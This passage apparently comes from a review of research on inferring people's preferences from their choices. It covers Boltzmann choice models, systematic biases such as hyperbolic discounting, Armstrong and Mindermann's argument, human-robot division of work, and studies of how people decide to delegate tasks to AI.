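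Economists often deal with this by assuming a fixed reward for one action in every situation, for instance that handing a ticket back is worth exactly zero. If the discount factor and the worker's beliefs are also known, the remaining rewards can be worked out from the choices. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice perfectly yet recover the wrong rewards and mispredict what people will do after a change. Observing the same person in different environments is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between them. The firm's change of policy allows this kind of comparison.

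### Errors that do not average out

All of this assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann rule, which allows only for random errors, but many human errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer using the rule would infer that they value smoking, and would correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow. A model can therefore predict a person's choices well and still be misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how the person really chooses.

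Some systematic errors depend on which other options are available. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their own utilities. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give an invented example in which 70% of people choose a sightseeing trip to Paris and 30% choose one to London, both with free coffee. The organiser then adds a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee. By the Boltzmann rule, the new trip draws people from both of the others, so London with coffee must fall below 30%. Psychologists have observed the opposite in choices like this: the inferior trip makes the similar but better one more popular, so the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%. On the support desk, one very bad dispute in the queue could make an ordinary dispute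 look attractive, and an observer using the Boltzmann rule would infer that the worker had started to like disputes.

In De Peuter and colleagues' model, people have stable preferences but only a rough sense of how much each option is worth to them. They combine this with rough comparisons, such as "this one is cheaper", and choose the option with the highest expected utility. The model predicted human choices better than the Boltzmann formula in all four datasets, which covered hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. But for districts and cars, a statistical correction did better still. It lets the weight of each feature shift with the average of the options on offer, and has no psychological theory behind it. The evidence that context affects choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for this model's explanation of why.

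People may also act on false beliefs or abandon their own plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models both errors, using hyperbolic discounting for the second. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for, say, 1 / (1 + d) of its value. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts for $3.44 and the $100 for $3.23, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

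This kind of discounting can make a support worker procrastinate. Suppose a dispute takes 2 units of effort and brings 3.5 units of satisfaction the next day, when the customer replies. On Monday, the worker thinks about doing one on Tuesday. The effort counts for 2/2 = 1 and the satisfaction for 3.5/3 = 1.17, so the plan looks worthwhile. On Tuesday, the effort counts for the full 2 and the satisfaction for only 1.75, so the worker postpones the dispute to Wednesday, when the same thing happens. Judging by the log, the worker never wants to do disputes, although without discounting the satisfaction from each one exceeds the effort by 1.5 units.

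Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee such a change of mind, from sophisticated people, who do. In their main example, a naive person looking for lunch sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, passes a Donut Store and gives in. A sophisticated person with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Someone who simply wanted donuts would be unlikely to take the naive person's route, because another Donut Store was closer to the start, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would be unlikely to take the longer one.

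The model uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random noise are, given the path taken. From the first path, it infers that the person is either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than the donuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. The path could also reflect a false belief. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, perhaps the person wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

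In a test with three lunches, the person ate at the Donut Store twice and once took the long route to the cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human participants agreed. The 54% has a margin of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split, but even then many people don't simply count choices.

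In the other experiments, participants' explanations depended heavily on background knowledge. When 120 participants knew that the person was familiar with the area and had seen two earlier trips to the cafe, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who lacked this information, more often suggested that the person didn't know about the nearer Donut Store or liked the other branch better. These are again onlookers' judgements, which may be wrong.

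### Short planning and poor memory

People with consistent tastes may also stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates a person's goals together with their inference budget, which is how much planning they do before acting. According to the MIT News article *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* (2024), the researchers run a planning algorithm on the problem, record what it would choose after each step, and look for the step at which its decisions match the person's. For example, a chess player who captures a piece that a slightly longer search would reveal as bait probably stopped planning before that point.

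Jacob and colleagues tested this model on people's routes, utterances and chess moves, and it matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on all three. The inferred budgets also tracked players' skill and the difficulty of the task, as we would expect if the budgets measured planning.

In the two-day problem, the meaning of a choice depends on whether the worker plans for both days or only for today. An observer who considers both equally likely learns almost nothing from seeing the worker do the reset first. If the three values of k start with a probability of one third each, the probability of k = 1 falls to 0.28, that of k = 0 stays at 0.33 and that of k = −1 rises to 0.38. To learn more, the observer would need to see some choices that don't affect tomorrow.

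Computational rationality is a broader theory on which people choose as well as their limited memory, attention and time allow. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) applies it to memory and has an AI system learn about its user during the interaction. The simulated user stands in a corridor, can look at an object in a side room, and must then walk to the exit marked with the same object. At every step, the user has some chance of forgetting each remembered sighting. With perfect memory, the user looks once and walks to the exit. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the user looks several times before leaving, and with a 70% chance, the user turns back on the way to check again. A user who instantly forgets everything guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think some of these users liked visiting the room.

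The AI system keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and simulates what the user might remember under each one. After every action, it gives more weight to the rates under which that action was likely. Halfway through one run, its estimate was still split between 0.4 and 0.6 because both rates produce similar behaviour, but after 100 steps the average error across runs was below 0.01. An assistant built on these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, to give moderately forgetful users more reminders and advice, and to tell the most forgetful users where to go, since they would forget a reminder immediately.

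These users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the system assumed. The system was given their goal from the start, so it estimated their limits but not their preferences.

*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the reward, but studies real people. In a screening test for cognitive decline, 400 older adults described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. Kang and colleagues reduce each transcript to five numbers. One is a counterpart of beta and measures how closely a participant's moves follow the value of each move. The other four are speaking time, amount of text, turns of dialogue and length of pauses, each compared with what is usual for the number of moves described.

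Kang and colleagues call these four numbers effort parameters, but they don't measure how much a person dislikes the effort, since someone may talk at length and enjoy it. The numbers do add information to the choices. In artificial pairs of records with matching averages for speech and pauses, those averages separated the two records no better than chance, while the five numbers separated them almost perfectly. The gain was smaller with real participants. On people not used for fitting, the five numbers scored 0.67 at detecting cognitive impairment, compared with 0.63 for the test's own total score, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

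The model uses the same reward for everyone, with a small penalty for each step. It cannot represent wandering the aisles as a preference, so a participant who likes to wander gets a lower value for the counterpart of beta. On a support desk, a long pause before opening a dispute could likewise distinguish two workers who choose the same tickets, but it would not show whether the pause comes from reluctance, doubt or care.

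### What if we assume neither the wants nor the errors?

Each of these models assumes limits on what people might want, how they might choose, or both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that without such limits a system could learn nothing about what a person wants, even from perfect data.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour, but they assume the best case, in which the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

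If we allow every possible planner, meaning every rule that turns a reward into behaviour, then any reward fits any behaviour. This is because one of those planners produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

Suppose we know a worker's complete rule, which is to take the reset unless the dispute pays more than one unit extra. At least three explanations fit this rule.

| Planner | What the worker wants | What a helpful assistant would do |
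|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | More pay and less effort | Take disputes off the worker's hands |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | Less pay and more effort | Hand over disputes and cut the pay |
| Indifferent: follows the rule whatever the reward | Nothing in particular | Anything |

The anti-rational explanation is the scale ambiguity with a negative factor. Multiplying the utilities by 2 and halving beta changed neither the predicted choices nor the order of the worker's preferences. Multiplying the utilities and beta by −1 also leaves the predicted choices the same, but it reverses the order of preferences.

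More observation does not help, because the observer already knows everything the worker would do. If we changed the pay, offered help with disputes or rewarded attempts, all three explanations would predict the same response. Asking the worker would not help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could say the opposite of what it values.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their last premise is that wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one by this measure, or simpler.

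They argue that any explanation that fits the behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some explanations are barely more complex than the behaviour. In one, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The reward is 1 for each action they would take and 0 for any other, so a worker who forgets a ticket wanted to forget it. Another explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. In a third, the person follows a fixed routine and wants nothing.

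The explanation we would recognise as true must also describe the person's biases, which are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which an irrelevant number, taken from people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and a critic could argue that researchers will eventually find a compact theory of human error.

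Such a theory would still not let Occam's razor identify what the worker wants. Negating both the true planner and the true reward gives an explanation that is only a few symbols longer but reverses everything the worker wants. If a system gave both explanations equal probability, every action it could take for the worker would have an expected value of zero, because the gain under one explanation would cancel the loss under the other.

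The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Their result covers languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also considered measures of simplicity that take running time into account, but these do not solve the problem either.

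Nobody meets a fully anti-rational person, but ordinary psychology can also make one choice support opposite readings. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player holds a hand that only one unlikely combination could beat, and her opponent is betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want to win and trust the odds, or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and in both cases she acts sensibly on what she believes.

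Watching her play other hands would probably settle the question, especially a hand in which she knew his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice, but point out that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires assuming a great deal about people.

### Adding assumptions about people

People often agree about what someone wants and where they went wrong, so something must narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves attribute this to shared normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody could derive from observation alone. Their answer is consistent with the argument except for the idea that simplicity is all we may use to choose between explanations that fit.

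The modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the anti-rational worker. Every calculation with a positive beta makes this assumption.

We can't tell from the log what the procrastinator wants. On Monday, the worker prefers to do a dispute on Tuesday, but on Tuesday prefers not to. If we trust plans made in advance, the worker wants to do disputes and needs help getting started. If we trust choices made in the moment, the worker dislikes disputes and the plans are wishful thinking. On both views the worker gets what they want most of the time, and both fit the log. A designer has to choose which view to build into the system or have the system keep both possibilities open.

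Another reply, drawn from psychology, rejects the premise that every planner is a candidate. Researchers have studied human planning for decades and know that some planners are common and others never occur. The models of temptation, short planning and poor memory take this approach, and its success depends on choosing the right planners. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this choice matters, using simulated people whose rewards and biases they had set themselves. They note that with real people, an experimenter who was wrong about the biases behind people's behaviour or reports would remain mistaken about what those people want.

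In simulations, nearly every bias made inference more accurate at some strength, provided that the system knew the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The researchers had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from, but such people can be hard to read because they sometimes do the same thing whatever they want. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the reward, while the far-sighted drivers' behaviour supplied almost none.

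Random errors can be informative in the same way. At equal pay, a worker who never erred would take the reset every time, whether k was 0.1 or 3. With beta at 1, the worker takes it 52% of the time when k is 0.1 and 95% of the time when k is 3. The system can therefore infer how much the worker minds effort from how often the worker errs, but only if it knows beta.

When Chan and colleagues' system wrongly modelled biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its estimates of what they valued were often worse than the estimates it started with. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The system infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

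The two-day problem shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a worker with k = 1 thinks only about today and does the reset first on three occasions, while the system assumes that the worker plans for both days. The probability it assigns to k = 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.002, and the probability it assigns to the worker enjoying effort reaches 0.84. More data of the same kind would raise that second probability further.

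An imperfect model of the bias can still help, though. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, the system did better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption when it had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness. For a support desk, this suggests that asking whether a worker looks ahead at all matters more than measuring exactly how far. Nobody has yet shown this with real workers, who have several biases at once.

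### Learning from unclear cases

Another reply is to observe more varied decisions. This can't answer Armstrong and Mindermann by itself, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. We also have to reject the premise that every planner is a candidate. Once we limit the planners, which situations we observe matters a great deal, as it did when varying the pay separated beta from k.

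Laidlaw and Russell prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that preferences can be easier to identify when the person choosing is unsure of the facts. For example, no official would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so the decision not to quarantine reveals nothing about the official who makes it. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test, some officials would impose a quarantine and others would not, depending on how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

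Suppose some tickets look like resets but hide a billing problem, and the worker can read the account history before closing a ticket. Let q be the probability of a hidden problem, given what the ticket shows. Let c be the worker's loss from reading the history when there is no hidden problem, and 1 − c the loss from missing one, with the two losses scaled to add up to one. The expected loss is (1 − q) · c from reading and q · (1 − c) from closing the ticket unread. Reading is at least as good as closing the ticket unread when q is at least c.

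The worker's preference therefore shows up as a threshold. Someone who starts reading at q = 0.25 treats a missed problem as three times as bad as a wasted read. If the subject line always revealed whether there was a problem, q would be either 0 or 1, and workers with very different thresholds would behave alike. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then recover the threshold from any number of decisions.

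They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a system needs

log(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how common tickets with a q close to the threshold are. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If such tickets are ten times rarer, it takes 738. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

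The result depends on several conditions. The system must know q for every ticket, but on a real support desk it would have to estimate q from past cases. The worker must prefer a correct decision to an incorrect one. This normative assumption excludes the anti-rational worker from the start. The worker must also choose the best rule for their own value of c, without random errors.

Laidlaw and Russell relax only the last of these conditions, by allowing the worker to choose the best rule from a limited set, for example because they read only the subject line. If the system knows which information the worker uses, it can calculate a corresponding probability for each ticket and apply the same formula. If it doesn't, it needs many more decisions, and halving the permitted error can roughly quadruple the number. Inference also requires a technical condition that, roughly, excludes cases in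 which two ways of reading tickets lead to the same decisions at the worker's own threshold but to different ones at other thresholds. If we know only that the worker's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, even unlimited data will not determine c.

Laidlaw and Russell leave open what happens when people misjudge probabilities. A worker who overestimates small risks would read many account histories, and the calculation would make it seem that the worker hardly minds the effort of reading.

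## Choosing one's share of the work alongside an AI partner

People who work alongside an AI system have to judge their partner as well as the tasks. A support worker who leaves a billing dispute to the AI system is trusting it to treat the customer well enough, and may misjudge this just as they may misjudge the risk of a hidden billing problem. Sharing work also gives people preferences about who does what, which they don't have when working alone.

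A person unloading a dishwasher with a robot may have a preference about the result, such as wanting the glasses to end up in the left-hand cupboard, whoever puts them there. The person may also have a contribution preference, which is a preference about which part of a joint task one does oneself, such as liking to unload the glasses. Or the person may have a preference about what the partner does, such as wanting the robot to keep away from the glasses.

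Any of these could lead the person to take the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, use a similar example in which the person doesn't trust the robot with fragile things. We could tell the explanations apart if a careful housemate offered to help. Someone who enjoys unloading glasses would want to keep the job, while someone who distrusts the robot would gladly pass it to the housemate. Someone who cares only about where the glasses go in the cupboard would let either the housemate or the robot unload them, once that helper knew the right place.

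### How a robot can learn which part a person wants

Zhao and colleagues describe the shared task as a game in which the person and the robot act at the same time and see what the other has done. The team's reward is a sum:

R = R_task + R_robot + R_human.

R_task measures progress on the job, for example one point for each object unloaded. R_robot depends on the robot's actions and is low for those it does badly, such as gripping a smooth glass with two fingers. R_human depends on the person's actions and represents their contribution preference. The person knows all three parts, but the robot has to learn R_human. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot has no constraints of its own to weigh against what the person wants.

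To learn from the person's actions, the robot needs a choice rule, and this rule has to include what the person expects from the robot. Taking a glass is a good move only if the robot then does something useful. Zhao and colleagues assume that the person counts on the best possible response. For each action a_h that the person could take, the robot calculates the highest team reward that any action a_r of its own could have produced:

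r_best(a_h | θ) = max over a_r of R(a_h, a_r | θ),

where θ is one hypothesis about the person's preference. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates the robot's beliefs.

Suppose one glass and one plate are left, and the robot's own reward is 1 for the glass and 3 for the plate. The robot considers the person equally likely to prefer glasses (3 for the glass, 2 for the plate) or plates (2 for the glass, 3 for the plate). The task reward is the same either way, so it cancels out.

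Someone who prefers glasses can expect 3 + 3 = 6 from taking the glass and 2 + 1 = 3 from taking the plate. Someone who prefers plates can expect 2 + 3 = 5 from the glass and 3 + 1 = 4 from the plate, so even they should usually take the glass, because the robot handles it so badly. With beta at 1, the probability of taking the glass is 0.95 for someone who prefers glasses and 0.73 for someone who prefers plates. When the person takes the glass, the robot's belief that they prefer glasses rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. A system that ignored the robot's side of the work would raise it to 0.73. If the person took the plate instead, the belief that they prefer plates would rise to 0.85, since they would be giving up a better division of the work to get the plate.

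The experiments used a coarser version of this update, in which the robot only checks whether the person's action was the best available under each hypothesis. If it was best under one hypothesis but not another, the odds shift by a factor of about 2.2. In the example, taking the glass is best under both, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

After each update, the basic version of the robot chooses the action with the highest expected team reward, averaged over its beliefs and its predictions of what the person will do. An information-seeking version adds a bonus for actions that lead to situations where the person's next choice could be revealing. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, which is highest when all hypotheses are equally likely. For each of its actions, it estimates how much the person's most revealing next choice could reduce that entropy. The bonus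 disappears once the leading hypotheses all predict the same action from the person.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three bowls and a cup. The robot gets 7 points for unloading the cup and 4 for a bowl. The person gets 10 for the cup and 4 for a bowl, but based on the robot's information, it could be the other way round. If the robot reaches for the cup, the person can only take bowls, which doesn't reveal which item they prefer. If the robot takes a bowl first, the person can choose between a bowl and the cup, and takes the cup. The team then earns 25 points instead of 22, because the cup is worth 3 more to the person than to the robot.

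### Simulated partners and a small pilot

In the main simulation, a person and a robot cleared away three types of object over six rounds, and the heavy ones needed both of them at once. Zhao and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 random settings of the rewards. The robot's problem was easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because it already knew the set of values the person attached to the objects and only had to work out which value belonged to which object.

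They compared their two robots with two existing methods. One, Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, learned one reward for the whole team without separating its parts. The other, pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment, assumes the person chooses actions that teach the robot.

Each method that relied on a model of the person did well when the simulated person matched that model. Zhao and colleagues' robots had the advantage with a person who counted on the best response, and the pragmatic-pedagogic robot did with a person who taught. A fairer test used a simulated person who considered all the robot's actions equally likely, which none of the methods assumed. Zhao and colleagues' robots still did better than the others, and they reached the best possible score when this person made no random errors. The robots can therefore be somewhat wrong about what people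 expect and still do well, although this simulated person still chose by a simple formula.

Seeking information did not significantly improve performance in this task, and it lowered reward in the early rounds, when the robot sometimes did nothing in order to watch. It helped more in a second simulation, a space game in which one player acts as bait for an enemy ship and the other shoots it. If the robot moves into position as bait, the person has to shoot, even if they would have preferred to be the bait. A robot that waited for a turn could see which role the person took. Watching first seems to help when the robot's move would take away the person's choice.

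Zhao and colleagues then ran a pilot with five people, who each played three rounds of the clearing task with each of the four robots. These are the average scores in the final round, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

| Robot | Final-round score |
|---|---|
| Information-seeking version | 86% |
| Basic version | 72% |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment | 48% |

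The researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small, and one or two different participants could have changed the order. They suggest that people behave more like someone who expects a good response than like a teacher. In the earlier tile experiment, people taught because they were told to. Calculating a score relative to the best possible reward also requires knowing what each action is worth to the participant, so the pilot provides little evidence about the preferences people bring with them.

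R_human depends only on the person's own actions, so it can't represent preferences about what the robot does. In the dishwasher example, if the person takes the glasses because they distrust the robot, the method can only infer that they like unloading glasses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have preferences about the robot's part, and that representing those preferences would require a different reward function.

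The confusion would matter once a different robot took over. According to Zhao and colleagues, one advantage of separate rewards is that a robot could pass on what it has learned to another with different abilities, because the person's preferences stay the same. That works if the person enjoys the job, but if they only distrusted the old robot's grip, a new robot with soft fingers would needlessly leave the glasses alone.

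### Later work with robots

*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) deals with preferences about what the robot does. It separates what a task requires of the robot from what the user would merely like, and treats the user's preferences as conditions that a plan should meet if possible. The robot learns these preferences by asking users, so far simulated, to choose between possible behaviours.

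A robot can also learn from both kinds of preference at once. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a robot that plans using estimates of how the person wants the task done and how burdensome each contribution is for them. It also works out whether knowing more about those preferences would improve the plan. The researchers demonstrated the method on a real conveyor.

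*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) extends the idea of creating revealing situations to shared cooking, where many recipes begin with the same steps and the robot has to find out which dish the person is making. The robot used critical decision points to identify the recipe earlier than it did with two existing methods, one of which chose actions to gain as much information as possible. However, the recipe is a preference about the result, and knowing it doesn't establish which cooking tasks the person wants to do.

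People can also tell the robot what to do. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants and a robot arranged pieces into figures. When the system assigned the work, the participant and the robot each got seven activities. When participants could give spoken instructions, such as asking the robot to do the upper part of a tree, they did 8.7 activities on average, and no two divided the work the same way. All but two preferred being able to give instructions, partly because they felt more in control and found the robot more predictable. They may therefore have taken on some of the extra work because they liked being in charge rather than because they liked the activities.

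The tasks people choose can also depend on what they are able to do. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, note that someone who leaves a bulky object to a robot may have a strategy or may be unable to carry it. They tried to infer people's abilities from 225 recorded rounds of a cooking game, in which 15 participants played under restrictions such as not being able to handle vegetables. Comparing each round with a single ideal plan worked badly because people found many different ways to cook the same dish. Comparing it with a varied set of plans reduced the error by 41–48%. Even a correct list of abilities did not predict what a partner would do when several strategies worked equally well. Tisnikar and colleagues leave estimating abilities and preferences together to future work.

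### Changing roles in a chess game

A study of chess players helps explain why people change their share of the work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used a variant called hand-and-brain chess. On each turn, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which move to make with it. Before every move, the 21 players chose one of these roles and left the other to an AI partner.

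Before playing, the 21 players said which role they would prefer with hypothetical partners of different strengths. With a weaker or equally strong partner, 13 wanted to be the brain. With a partner rated more than 100 points above them, 14 wanted to be the hand. For many of them, then, even the stated preference depended on how good the partner was.

In the actual game, Nargund and colleagues did not tell the players that their AI partner had a fixed rating of 1500, typical of an intermediate club player, so the players had to work out its strength for themselves. The players' own ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. They made 1,167 moves in total, 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain, and switched roles on 405 of them. The role counts alone would suggest that the players hardly cared which role they had.

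In interviews after the game, many players said they took the hand role to save effort, because the AI partner's choice of piece left them fewer moves to consider. One player did this throughout the opening, where there are many possible variations. Others said they took the brain role to limit the damage the AI partner could do. After an early move lost a knight, one player began naming pieces that left the AI less room for error.

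Some players chose roles to test the AI partner. For example, when one of their pieces was under threat, one player took the hand role to see whether the AI partner would choose to move it to safety. Such a choice may be worse in the short term but makes later choices better, just as Zhao and colleagues' information-seeking robot gives up the cup to learn about the person. A system that mistook the test for a preference for the hand role would do so early on, when it has few other choices to go by.

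Two players responded to time pressure by choosing opposite roles. One went back to being the hand when time was short, because they found it slow to be the brain, who had to choose a piece and also guess what the AI partner would do with it. Another became the brain because the AI partner would move quickly, even if the move was not the best. Their choices alone would suggest opposite preferences, although both players wanted to save time.

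The players gave these reasons in retrospect, and one measurement fits them less well. Nargund and colleagues expected more switches in difficult positions. They used a fragility score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more critical positions. Fragility before the choice was slightly higher on turns when players switched, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.126).

Nargund and colleagues suggest that how hard a position feels depends on the player's experience, plans, confidence and opinion of the AI partner, so two equally fragile positions can feel very different. The players' reasons suggest another explanation. In a dangerous position, some people want the brain role to keep control, and others want the hand role to have fewer options. They only need to switch if they don't already have the role they want, so difficulty could affect many choices without making switches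 more common overall.

The researchers also trained a program to predict switches while the player was still thinking. It used the board position, eye movements, timing and the history of the game. On players whose games it had not seen, its area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a program ranks real switches above other cases, was 0.56. Random ranking would score 0.39. About half of the switches it predicted happened, and it predicted 56% of all the switches that happened. These predictions are better than chance but far too unreliable for an AI partner to change roles on its own initiative.

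A detailed numerical description of the board alone scored 0.51, while eye movements and timing without the board scored only 0.42. This qualifies the researchers' conclusion that preferred roles depend more on subjective difficulty than on the objective state of the task. Fragility did not predict switching, but something else about the position did, possibly the stage of the game, since some players preferred to be the hand in the opening.

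Moves were worse on average after players switched roles, so switching was not a sign that they had found a better division of the work. A strong chess engine rated the average move after a switch 0.79 of a pawn worse than the best move, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Perhaps reconsidering the roles distracted players, or perhaps they switched when they were out of ideas. Either way, a model that assumes people choose the role that leads to the best result would be wrong about many of these choices.

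Professional designers also seem to assess an AI partner before deciding what to do themselves. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, observed 12 designers who shared a canvas with an AI agent and gave it 255 pieces of work. In about a third of these, the designer worked on the canvas while the agent was still busy. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do tended to watch first, even when they saw a reason to step in. Those who did step in sometimes wanted a result sooner or thought the quality was slipping. Others discovered what they wanted only when they saw the agent's unfinished work, so they had no settled preference to infer beforehand.

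### How well people predict what AI will save them

Inferring what people value would be easier if their beliefs about an AI partner were accurate, because an observer could then use the AI system's real performance in place of those beliefs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested whether such beliefs are accurate in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. People could do each task, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a paragraph, alone in under five minutes.

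In one study, Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how much time and effort the tasks would take, with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
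| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People knew roughly how long they would take alone but expected to be twice as fast with AI as they were. They forgot or underestimated the time it takes to write a prompt and read the answer. On the easier half of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Their error about effort was smaller and came from overestimating how hard the tasks would be without help.

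AI did save effort, though, so someone who delegates these tasks to avoid thinking is right that AI makes them easier. In another of the studies, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who chose to work alone, but they may have used AI for the tasks they found hard. Random assignment avoids this problem.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026 standards. With a better model, people would still have to write prompts and read answers, though perhaps not with an assistant that already had access to the task. The results also come from paid online participants doing trivial tasks, and the gap could be much smaller for work that takes hours.

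People were also poor at predicting whether they would use AI at all. When asked how they would prefer to do each task, they chose AI 33% of the time, but a separate group with a chatbot on the page used it for 47% of tasks. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who got this task did. Because the groups were separate, the comparison shows a gap between averages, not how many individuals misjudged themselves.

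### What a choice to delegate reveals

An observer who uses the AI system's real performance can badly misjudge what a person values. Suppose someone cares only about time and gives a task to the AI system in 73% of cases. With beta at 1, the expected saving must be worth 1 unit of utility. If the person expects to save 55.7 seconds, each second is worth about 0.018 units. An observer who uses the true saving of 7.5 seconds would put the value at 0.133 units per second, more than seven times too high. On the easy tasks, where AI was slower, the observer would conclude that the person prefers to lose time.

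Recent experience with AI can change how often people choose to use it, even if they like the tasks just as much. In their last study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Because assignment was random, both groups should have liked the tasks equally on average, but an observer who saw only the later choices would infer that the people who started with AI liked them less.

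People who had started with AI were less convinced that working alone was faster, so a change in beliefs may partly explain the result. Habit may also matter. Most of the reasons people gave Yu and colleagues concerned saving time or effort, but some people said they were curious about the answer, and one had used AI simply because it was there. An observer who saw only the choice to use AI could not tell these reasons apart.

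Questionnaires also suggest that opinions of AI matter more than a general taste for thinking. In Yu and colleagues' first study, a favourable attitude to AI predicted how often people used it, but Need for Cognition did not. An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), had similar results. It asked people how much of a task they would want to give to AI, for 100 tasks ranging from housework to jury duty. Among answers about doing the task oneself, willingness to delegate rose with trust in the AI's ability (a correlation of 0.52) and with trust that it would act in the person's interest (0.48). It had no significant correlation with the effort a task required or, after correcting for the number of tests, with finding the task enjoyable or meaningful (−0.10).

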